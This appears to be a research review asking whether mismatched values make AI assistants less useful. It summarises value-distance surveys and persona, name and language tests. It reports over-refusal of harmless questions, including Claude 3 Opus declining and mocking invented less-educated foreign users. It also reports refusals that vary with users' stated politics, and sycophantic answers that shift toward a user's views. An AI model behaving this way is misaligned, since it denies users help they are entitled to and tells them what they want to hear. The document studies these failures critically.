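# Do value mismatches between AI models and their users make the models less useful?

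## What a value mismatch is and how its cost can be measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Hundreds of millions of people use chat assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for help with letters, homework, code, medical questions and family quarrels. Every assistant's answers reflect values as well as facts, including some standard for what is rude, what is dangerous, how much weight a parent's wishes deserve and which requests to refuse. A small number of companies set these standards, partly on purpose and partly through the text they happened to train on, and many users do not share them.

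A *value mismatch* is a difference between the priorities a model expresses or acts on and those of the person using it. A mismatch is not necessarily harmful. A devout farmer can complete a whole spreadsheet with a secular chatbot without any disagreement, then disagree with it within the first minute of a conversation about a daughter's marriage. Measuring how much a mismatch reduces a model's usefulness requires looking at what users get out of the model and ruling out more ordinary reasons why one group might get less than another.

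### Values, goals and preferences

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that people conflate in ordinary speech. *Values* are desirable end states or ways of behaving that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide decisions. *Goals* are the concrete results someone pursues in a particular task to serve those values. *Preferences* are rankings of the available options, given the person's goals and values.

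Their opening example shows why the levels matter. A digital assistant answers a supervisor's email, and a student writes to ask for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The assistant politely refuses because the supervisor values consistency and has refused such requests before. But the supervisor would have said yes this time, because care for the student outweighed consistency. The assistant ranked the supervisor's values incorrectly even though it had a full record of past choices.

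Much of the research on aligning AI with human values skips these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers that cite at least one of four influential works on training models with human feedback. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the model should follow. These percentages are uncertain, because the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. One answer was much more common than the other, so chance alone would have produced agreement not far below that. Still, such disagreement would be unlikely to produce results this extreme if most papers did define values.

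Hegemann and colleagues also built a questionnaire for *perceived* value alignment, meaning how far a person feels that a system shares their priorities after watching it act. They began with 1,429 items from earlier studies, cut them to 274, and had seven experts pick out the 106 most relevant. A first sample of 607 people then rated scenarios that included a self-driving car, a photo editor and a travel assistant, and a second sample of 259 confirmed the structure. Thirteen statements survived, in two groups:

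- *Value understanding* has eight statements on whether the system grasps what matters to the user, such as whether it "knows why I prefer a certain action."
- *Value manifestation* has five statements on whether its actions reflect what matters, all worded negatively, such as whether it "led me away from what I wanted."

Respondents answer each item on a scale from 1 to 5. The researcher reverses the negative items, averages each group of items, and takes the mean of the two averages as the overall score. No population norms exist, so a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with another score.

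A low score on the value manifestation subscale shows that users feel badly served but not whether a value mismatch is the reason, which limits its use for measuring the effects of a mismatch. To check that the scale could separate good systems from bad ones, Hegemann and colleagues showed some people a travel assistant that planned a budget trip to London, England, and showed others one that booked London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The value manifestation scores differed by almost one standard deviation. But confusing two cities is a mistake that few people would call a difference in values. The subscale also correlated at 0.67 with a standard measure of how reliable and competent people think a system is. All the participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and they watched or read about systems instead of using them.

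A mismatch can also be resolved during a conversation. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. On that view, if a user corrects an assistant in the second message, the mismatch has taken one message to fix.

### Where a model's norms come from

A model first learns from an enormous body of raw text, and leanings already appear at this stage. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models, which score answers so that training can push an assistant toward the higher-scoring ones. Some were built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. When the question was what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to versions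 of "Love". A Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave its top scores to "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings, and found the same difference. They traced it to the word probabilities of the underlying models before any reward-model training.

The mathematics of reward training explains why the starting point is hard to erase. In its standard form, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is

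new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β sets how hard the reward pushes. An answer that the raw text made very unlikely needs a very large reward to become common. And since the reward model itself starts life as a language model, the reward carries some of the same leaning.

*Post-training* follows a model's initial training and uses human or AI judgements to shape how the model answers. It usually starts with sample conversations for the model to imitate. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama models and Qwen models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba, throughout this stage. They asked 550 questions about contested topics and classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. On immigration, one Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.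 After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both are popular datasets intended to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them a position on immigration.

**Raters' comparisons.** Next, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks one. A common model of these choices turns them into scores r:

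P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training then favours the answers with higher scores. But a rater's preference may not reflect their values, because they may pick an answer for being shorter or friendlier. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in two widely used comparison datasets differed mostly in style, and that training on them hardly changed the models' stances. When they made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, training could change stances a lot. One training method raised support for immigration by 0.53. Comparisons can therefore instil values, but the usual data mostly leaves earlier ones in place. The study used small open models, whereas big commercial models go through more training stages, with less published about each.

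It also matters who makes the comparisons. In a 2022 paper on training with human feedback, which Smart and colleagues quote, OpenAI conceded that the result reflected the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers." In the papers Smart and colleagues reviewed, the rater pools with a stated size usually had fewer than 100 people.

Companies also write their standards down and have people or other models grade answers against them. The best-known standard, from Anthropic researchers in 2021, is that answers should be helpful, honest and harmless, and Smart and colleagues found it throughout the literature. Graders have to use a lot of their own judgment to apply each of those words. For example, frank advice to leave a husband might count as honest in one place and harmful in another. Written rules, rater instructions and the training built on them make up what can be called *developer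 norms*, the standards of good behaviour that a company builds into its model.

**Refusal training.** Finally, developers train models to decline some requests. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave models a values survey in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, and some models declined to answer certain questions. Llama 3.1 8B would not rate how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are under any of the 30 wordings tried. AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, declined a question about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute these refusals to safety training, which seems likely, though they did not inspect the training itself. Of all the sources of norms, refusal training reduces usefulness most visibly, since the user gets no answer.

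### Turning values into a distance

*Value distance* is a number for how far a model's answers to a values survey lie from those of a population. The usual survey is the World Values Survey, which has asked representative samples in some 120 countries and territories about religion, family, trust and politics. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which the journal *PNAS Nexus* published in 2024, set the pattern that later work follows or argues with. Their calculation goes like this:

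1. Take ten survey questions, on happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, priorities for the country, and the qualities children should learn.
2. Put all the answers on a common scale by subtracting each question's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Find the two weighted sums of the ten answers that capture the most variation between people. One runs from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" values (tolerance, participation, quality of life). The other runs from traditional to secular values.
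4. Rescale the sums to the units of a published cultural map, x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01, and average them for each country.
5. Put the same ten questions to the model, telling it to answer as an average human being, and run its answers through the same weights. Repeat with ten wordings and average.
6. Measure the straight line between the two points: d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²].

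On a map of 107 countries and territories, five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024 all landed nearest the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, the newest, was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, with Libya and Ghana almost as far away. The models' position could loosely be called "Western", but not "American". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that the United States lies closer to the survival side of the map than Australia and the Nordic countries do, so the models did not simply reproduce the average opinion of the country where they were built.

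Tao and colleagues also tried telling the model which country its imagined respondent came from. This reduced GPT-4o's distance for 71% of countries, and the average fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, apparently because the model's portrayal of a Finn was further from real Finns than its default answer had been.

All of those models are now old. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus on 40 countries. They asked each model to estimate how a population would divide among the possible answers. When they named no country, the estimates were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the average country's real position. When they named the country, the distance fell to 0.15 to 0.24. Their map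 uses different units from Tao's, so the distances in the two studies can't be compared. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so guessing the centre for every country would have been more accurate than the models' estimates with no country named. Even with the country named, three of the four models still placed people too far toward self-expression, and four of the five worst errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

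This audit measures only how accurately a model estimates people's views, such as what Iranians think about divorce. A model with accurate estimates may or may not use them when an Iranian asks for advice.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents on ten value dimensions instead of two axes. They measured the distance between each model and each country using both the centre and the spread of their answers. The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most of the models were further than that from even their closest country. About 92% of the squared gap came from differences between the centres. So a model can be very close to Finland on a two-axis map but resemble no country when more dimensions are included. This should not be too surprising, because Tao's two axes captured only 39% of the variation in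 people's answers.

Nguyen and Ahmad give the strongest reason not to rely on any exact figure. They repeated Tao's procedure with twelve models, mostly small or older ones plus Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model they could place, including Chinese ones, fell on the self-expression side. They then compared the noise in each model's answers (from random sampling and from rewording the prompt) with the spread between models on the same question. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases. Switching the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 map units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao's study. There is good evidence for the general lean toward self-expression, but not for ranking models by value distance or for claiming that one is 0.3 units closer to Brazil than another.

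### Why a survey answer may not predict behaviour on a task

Tao and colleagues themselves warned against assuming that a model's survey answers predict its behaviour in everyday use. People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with some of their real behaviour, but no such link has been established for models. A 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra, cited by Hegemann and colleagues, offers some evidence of a gap. It found discrepancies between the values models state and the actions they choose when the options reflect those values.

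The survey setting also differs from real use. In the survey, the model has to answer as an average human being, with a single number and no reasons. A real request comes with a purpose, details about the user and often explicit instructions about what they want. Someone who asks for a wedding speech that honours the elders, for example, has already overridden whatever rating the model would have given authority on a ten-point scale. Many tasks, such as writing a sorting function, have nothing to do with surveyed values like the importance of God.

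Value distance compares a model with a national average, but individuals differ from that average. Zhang and colleagues found five broad types of people in the survey data, and countries differed mainly in the proportion of each. A secular engineer in Amman may have values closer to the model's than to the neighbours', while a conservative pastor in Minnesota may have values far from the model's. Value distance is a decent guide to where a mismatch might make a model less useful, but showing that it does requires measuring what happened to the user.

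### Four outcomes and the gain gap

That measurement can take four forms.

*Task success* covers whether the user finished the job, how well, and how fast. It is easiest to compare when the task has a checkable answer, but values often matter least in such tasks.

A refusal counts against a model's usefulness only if it is an *over-refusal*, meaning that the model declined a harmless request. Researchers have to define "harmless" before they look at the results, because the developer and the user may disagree about which requests are harmless.

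*Advice quality* is how well a recommendation serves the person who asked. User ratings alone are not enough to measure it because of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Users may give high ratings to a model that repeats their values, even if it helps them less. Outside experts can have the opposite bias if they share the developer's norms and judge answers by them.

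*Adoption* is whether people use the tool at all, keep using it and trust it with more work. Measuring it captures lost usefulness that the other outcomes miss, since someone who gave up after one preachy answer contributes no failed tasks to the data. Adoption is also the outcome most affected by factors other than value mismatch.

For any of these, the *gain gap* is the benefit one group gets from using AI minus the benefit another group gets. The choice of units matters. Suppose Group A used to need 20 minutes for a report and now needs 10, while Group B used to need 30 and now needs 18. Group B saves more minutes (12 versus 10), but Group A saves a larger share of its time (50% versus 40%).

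| | Group A | Group B | Gain gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Share of time saved | 50% | 40% | +10 percentage points |
| Extra reports per hour | 3.0 | 1.3 | +1.7 |

B saves more minutes, but A saves a larger share of the original time. Someone who writes one report a day would prefer B's gain, while someone paid by the report would prefer A's, because A has gone from three reports an hour to six and B from two to three and a third. All three rows are correct, so a writer can choose the one that best supports a preferred conclusion. Any comparison of groups that start at different speeds, such as an experiment with Indian and American writers, should therefore report the times before and after so that readers can calculate the other measures.

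A gain gap between two groups using a tool also doesn't show what caused it. B's smaller percentage might come from a clash of values, or equally from B writing in a second language.

### Rival causes, and how to isolate values

Five other explanations can produce the same gap.

| Rival cause | How it opens a gap with no clash of values | What a study should hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Language ability | The model writes worse Hausa than English | The language of requests and answers |
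| Local knowledge | The model lacks facts about a tax form, a school system or a festival | The facts supplied in the prompt |
| Skill | One group knows the job, or the tool, better | Experience and performance without AI |
| Access | Old phones, slow connections or blocked services | Device, connection and availability |
| Price | One group can afford only a weaker free version | The model itself, at no charge to anyone |

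A change of language is a poor stand-in for a change of values, although a model's answers do change with the language of the question. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested whether the shift in models' political neutral point between languages tracks the speakers' values, as recorded in the World Values Survey. After correcting for the number of tests, it found no significant link on any topic.

A lack of local knowledge is the explanation hardest to separate from a value mismatch. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) distinguishes systems with the wrong objective from cases where the user and the system hold different information. Suppose an assistant plans a dinner for a Muslim family and suggests a wine. It may not have known who the guests were, or it may have known but lacked the rule about alcohol. The suggestion reflects a value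 mismatch only if the assistant knew both facts and still treated the rule as something a modern host can ignore. A simple test is to put the facts in the prompt and check whether the assistant still suggests wine. Models' measured distance from a country's values drops sharply when researchers name the country, which suggests that adding such facts would correct a good part of the default lean. However, a user has to think of naming the country, which takes some skill.

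The cleanest design crosses the groups with the assistants. Build two assistants on the same model, in the same language and with the same facts, and let only their written norms differ, with assistant *a* written to fit group A and assistant *b* to fit group B. Assign people in each group to one or the other at random. With some measure of success S, the effect of a match is

½ × [(S_Aa − S_Ab) + (S_Bb − S_Ba)]

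where S_Ab, for instance, is how well group A does with assistant *b*. If *a* is simply the better assistant for everyone, its advantage enters the first bracket with a plus and the second with a minus, and cancels. If group A is faster at everything, that cancels too, inside the first bracket. What does not cancel is an advantage that goes to one pairing only. Training *b* on text from group B's country would bring better local language and more local facts along with the local values, and the formula would credit all of it to values. This is the reason to change the norms through written instructions and leave the rest alone. Researchers should also check that participants noticed the difference, which is a good use for the scale that Hegemann and colleagues built.

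Few studies can do all that. A simpler approach compares people who differ in values but are otherwise similar, such as religious and secular users in one city who speak the same language, do the same job and pay for the same subscription. The two groups will still differ in age and schooling, so a careful study would match on those. If the religious users clearly got less from the tool even then, neither weak language ability nor a slow connection could explain it.

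## Tests that change who the user appears to be

The easiest way to look for a gain gap is to send a model the same question several times, each time with a different description of the person asking, and compare the answers. This requires no actual users. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), for example, pairs each request for advice with every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant, which makes eight versions that differ only in the description. If the answers differ consistently, the description must be the cause.

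With a score S for each answer (say 1 if correct and 0 if not), the effect of a description d over N questions is

(1/N) × Σ [S(question with d) − S(question with no description)]

This design rules out differences in skill, access and price, because no real person is involved. But it can detect a mismatch only if the model treats people differently. If a model gives everybody the same secular advice about marriage, the test finds no effect, even though the advice may suit one asker far better than another.

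### Quiz questions from invented people

Several later studies build on a test in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). The test used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered each question after a short first-person introduction from the asker, or with no introduction in the control condition.

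A language model wrote most of the introductions. Dr. Sharon Williams is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is imperfect. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, from a Russian village, fishes and repairs old cars. The percentage of questions each model refused was:

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
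|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| US, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| US, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused less educated foreigners, who were also the non-native speakers, three times as often as users with no biography. Neither trait alone raised refusals, since Claude refused less educated Americans and well-educated foreigners about as often as users with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse more often for any of these groups.

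Some of the refusals are hard to defend. When asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude declined and told the user that the question had nothing to do with his interests, such as fishing and cars. It also avoided questions from less educated Iranians and Russians about nuclear power, anatomy, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks, though it answered the same questions correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reviewed the refusals by hand and judged 43.74% of those given to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for educated users.

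Some of the replies labelled as mockery look more like role-play. Asked about the amniotic egg, Claude replied in a thick rural dialect that it had never heard of such a thing. The prompt contained only the user's introduction followed by the question, and Claude seems at times to have continued in the user's voice instead of answering him. This helps the user no more than mockery would, but role-play errors and prejudice need different fixes.

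Accuracy also fell, partly because refusals counted as incorrect. On the science questions, Claude scored 95.6% with no biography, about 92% for less educated Americans, 84% for less educated Chinese users and 80% for less educated Iranians. GPT-4 lost only two or three points for any of these groups. Country alone mattered little for highly educated users, whose introductions Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted from real doctoral students' web pages. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no significant differences between educated Americans, Iranians and Chinese. Claude did a few points worse for educated Iranians, and on TruthfulQA it did better for educated Chinese users than with no biography.

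Another comparison used pairs of biographies that were almost identical except for education. Claude's science score was 94.8% for the educated Iranian and 69.3% for the less educated one, the largest drop in the study that education alone could explain. GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Llama 3 fell from 88.7% with no biography to 66% for the less educated Iranian, but it also fell to 67% for the highly educated American. Because this small model did so badly for both, irrelevant text probably caused the drop.

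Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely introduce themselves before asking a quiz question, that their tests covered only English and a handful of countries, and that language models tend to produce caricatures when they write biographies. The caricature matters a lot here because Alexei's biography combines his broken English with his nationality, schooling and village.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested the effect of users' English fluency on its own. They made 190,911 variants of real writing requests, varying the fluency, and sent them to 34 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). The models didn't copy users' spelling mistakes, but they did mirror weak vocabulary and organisation, and their answers to the least fluent requests were substantially worse. The requests included no biography of the user, so some of Alexei's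 penalty may have been due to his English.

### Politics, age and football teams

Alexei never mentions a political or religious view, but Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested declared values on GPT-3.5 in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*. They had the model write five-sentence introductions for conservatives, liberals, various demographic groups and fans of every National Football League team. After each introduction, they made a request that GPT-3.5 refused only some of the time. Some requests were for political arguments, such as a case for nationalising all major industries, and others were for prohibited or dubious information, such as how people cheat on tests. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal, counting polite changes of subject as refusals.

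| | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of right-leaning requests | 44% | 76% |
| Refusals of left-leaning requests | 68% | 40% |

The average across both rows is 56% for the conservative and 58% for the liberal, so neither side was much worse off overall. Users who wanted the other side's case, such as a student preparing for a debate, did lose out. Declared politics made no significant difference to the refusal rate for prohibited information, so how often GPT-3.5 helped depended on the user's values only when the request was political.

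Demographic descriptions did affect how often GPT-3.5 refused requests for prohibited information. It refused women more often than men, younger people more often than the oldest group, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. These results are less reliable than the political ones, because Li and colleagues also found significantly different refusal rates on these requests between two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group. The wording of a few introductions may therefore account for part of the differences between groups.

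They also checked whether the model was guessing people's politics. For each persona they calculated

guardrail conservatism = ρ(persona, conservatives) − ρ(persona, liberals)

where ρ is the correlation between two patterns of refusals across all the requests. A high score means that GPT-3.5 refused this persona the same things it refused a declared conservative. Black, female and younger personas scored as more liberal than white, male and older ones. The scores for football fans tracked the real politics of each team's supporters, with a correlation of 0.42. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers met the most refusals of any fans, including 10% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on left-leaning requests. These guesses may be right on average, but they are no help to a Dallas Cowboys fan who happens to be a socialist.

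Li and colleagues tested a single model with personas that it had written itself, and they warn that the personas don't represent real groups.

### Names attached to real requests

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested a much weaker cue, the user's first name, on much more realistic requests. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated the answers again as if the user had a different name. They covered six models and names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. A language model compared the answers, and human raters checked a sample of its judgements.

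The study found no statistically significant differences in quality, such as accuracy or clarity, for any group. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of answers. A typical suspected case was a request for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of answers shifted with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when "5" was changed to "some" in the request. The highest rate on any task was just above 2%, for stories written by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before reinforcement learning, the last part of post-training, the models had biases 3 to 12 times larger. So this part of training made treatment more equal, at least on this measure.

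A first name carries far less information than a five-sentence biography, so these results don't contradict the biography studies. They suggest that ordinary users with only a name on file were in little danger of worse answers. However, human raters agreed with the language model's judgements less on race than on gender, and a company was assessing its own products using data that outsiders can't check. Eloundou and colleagues also point out that swapping names misses differences in how groups write and what they ask about.

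### Refusals and answers in newer models

The 2024 models are obsolete, and later researchers changed the questions as well as the models, so their results aren't direct repeats. The most current is by Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*. They built 2,700 user profiles from five traits (political ideology, race, gender, age and education) and put each one before questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. In three models, the percentage of first attempts that ended in a refusal varied with the user's stated ideology:

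| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6 | 33.3 | 21.2 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the time, and no trait changed that rate by more than 5 percentage points. The other open-weight models with enough data refused less than 1% of the time. So, much as in 2024, uneven refusals occur in some current models and are almost absent in others. But the groups refused most often have partly changed. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused white personas more often than those of any other race.

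These refusals also matter less to the user than the ones Claude 3 Opus gave. The questions asked the model to rate its own agreement with a policy on a five-point scale, and Haiku refused in 72% of its attempts on abortion. A user who can't get a chatbot's rating of abortion policy loses very little compared with one who can't find out when ovulation happens.

When the models did answer, their answers shifted toward the user's stated politics. Answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points on the five-point scale for Haiku, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had small effects by comparison.

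Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, shifted models' answers even more by adding one sentence. They asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker began "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%, since it had less room to rise.

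Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. When the person had not introduced themselves, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. A model's default lean may therefore be partly a guess about who is asking. Conservatives can remove much of the measured mismatch by saying in one sentence that they are conservative, though the result may be sycophancy rather than better help.

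In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether models react to a stated identity or to the way a person writes. They asked two open-weight models to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia. Some prompts included a one-line biography, such as "Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same line with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black". Others had no biography but gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Google's Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for the Black user than for the white one, while Qwen3-VL 8B never refused any user.

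Haq and Saldías's own counts cast doubt on their explanation that safety filters react to identity words. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, which is reasonable when the prompt stops mid-sentence. There were 630 evasions for the Black biography, 848 for the white and Singaporean biographies together, and 95 for standard English with no biography. Adding any biography had the larger effect, and the Black biography increased evasions further for reasons the experiment doesn't explain. The instruction in African American English led to 116 evasions, only slightly more than the one in standard English.

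### Stored memory and real accounts

Very few users begin a chat with a five-sentence biography, but assistants now store facts about their users and use them in later conversations. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), OpenAI designed ChatGPT's memory to leave out sensitive details such as race, religion and health unless the user asks it to keep them. It could still store a job, a home town or a hobby like Alexei's.

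Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, put user profiles into the memory of 15 models and gave the models a standard test of emotional understanding. One question asks what Kevin is most likely to feel when he gets an unexpected promotion (the answer is joy). Kevin isn't the user, so the user's background shouldn't affect the answer. Fang and colleagues also dropped questions whose answers might reasonably vary between backgrounds.

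Adding a user profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always lowering them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% when the user was wealthy and well connected, and 77.4% when the user faced hardship. Most of its drop came from adding any profile. The kind of profile mattered more for DeepSeek-R1, whose score fell from 84.9% to 81.6% for advantaged users and to 76.6% for disadvantaged ones. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, scored higher with both profiles.

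Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) ran the only one of these tests that used real accounts, reported in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 questions into their own logged-in chats. When asked to recommend companies, a model with no user history named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in the participants' accounts. Answers to two medical exam questions also varied more in those accounts, with some shifting to wrong options. The participants were Black and white men and women in equal numbers, but the study did not compare results between these groups. Personal context clearly changes answers outside the laboratory, but whether it makes them worse for some groups is still open.

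*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a method that detects personal details in a question, removes those that don't matter to the answer, and then generates the answer. This cut the differences in answer quality between identities by 77.4% on average without making the answers worse. The result suggests that the models knew enough to answer everyone well, and that irrelevant personal details lowered the quality of some answers.

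### Requests about a group

Other studies vary the group that the request is about. They are easy to confuse with tests that vary who the user appears to be, because both report "refusals by group". For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for hateful requests, such as a blog post saying that some group doesn't deserve education, and filled them in with 41 groups. They sent the resulting requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models refused most often when the target was Mexicans, Jews or Muslims, and most of the models also did so for transgender people. They refused least often for targets such as Americans, the French and Taoists.

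The prompts here don't describe the person asking, and the requests are deliberately harmful. A high refusal rate therefore protects the group targeted by the request rather than depriving it of help. Mexican users benefit when a model is reluctant to insult Mexicans, but would be worse off if it were reluctant to answer their questions. Protecting some groups more than others is a fault in a safety system, but it can't show that a model is less useful to people whose values differ from its own.

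### Values or stereotypes

On questions with one right answer, most of the evidence points to stereotyping. Alexei's love of fishing and folk music doesn't conflict with a model's priorities on questions about bar graphs or bombs. Claude 3 Opus assumed that he couldn't understand some answers and shouldn't have others, and broken English and role-play probably made the results worse. This is a *quality-of-service harm*, meaning that a system works less well for one group of users than for another. It matters to the people affected, but training a model on Russian villagers' values would not fix it.

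Tests that tell the model the user's politics come closer to testing values, and in these tests models mainly accommodate the user. Even this involves some stereotyping, since a model told that the user is conservative gives the opinions of a typical conservative, including on points where that user disagrees. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) compares models' answers to the World Values Survey with no user information, with a demographic profile, and after a long conversation about careers or investments. It argues that models adapt to a culture at the expense of what is distinctive about the individual.

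Test results also depend on how the model learns about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that different ways of signalling the same identity produced different disparities between groups, although the average answers for each group were similar. A gap measured by telling the model "I am a conservative" may therefore be larger or smaller than the gap for a real user whose politics emerge over months of conversation.

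The strongest sign that value mismatches might make models less useful is that Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives more often when only the user's stated ideology changed. But these refusals were to opinion questions. A more telling experiment would pair the same conservative and liberal profiles with ordinary tasks, such as writing a cover letter or answering a tax question, and compare the results. The closest existing evidence is from Li and colleagues, who found that users' declared politics made no significant difference to how GPT-3.5, an older model, handled non-political requests.

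## Tests that change the language or country of the request

People whose values differ from a model's often write to it in a different language, so changing the language of a request is closer to real use than adding an invented biography. But it changes several things at once, including who the user seems to be, how well the model understands the request, how well it writes the answer, and which local facts and customs matter. Tasks that don't involve values are a good place to start, because any loss of usefulness on them must come from something other than a value mismatch.

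### Tasks with a right answer

An employee in Madrid might give instructions in Spanish, paste in an English email thread and ask for a summary in Chinese. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short tasks in all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instructions, the source text and the answer. Depending on the task, the model had to recognise the real opinion behind an ironic remark, find the final time or room after a string of corrections, or describe a change of plan entirely in the requested language. Each model answered 2,430 requests.

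Every answer got three scores of 0 or 1, for having the right meaning, being in the right language and keeping to the requested format. The overall score multiplies them:

joint success = meaning × language × format

A correct summary in the wrong language therefore scores zero. Averaged over the 20 models, the percentage of answers that succeeded was:

| Language | Used for the instructions | Used for the source text | Used for the answer |
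|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.4 | 72.9 | 81.9 |
| Spanish | 75.5 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| Chinese | 73.7 | 75.0 | 70.6 |

The language of the instructions is the best clue to who the user is, and it changed the success rate by less than two points. On these tasks, then, the models did not do noticeably worse work for people who wrote to them in Spanish or Chinese. The language of the answer changed the rate by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 15.6). The trouble was mostly in writing the answer rather than understanding the task, since the lower success rate in Chinese disappeared when the model only had to find a final time, place or name (74.6% in Chinese and 74.3% in English).

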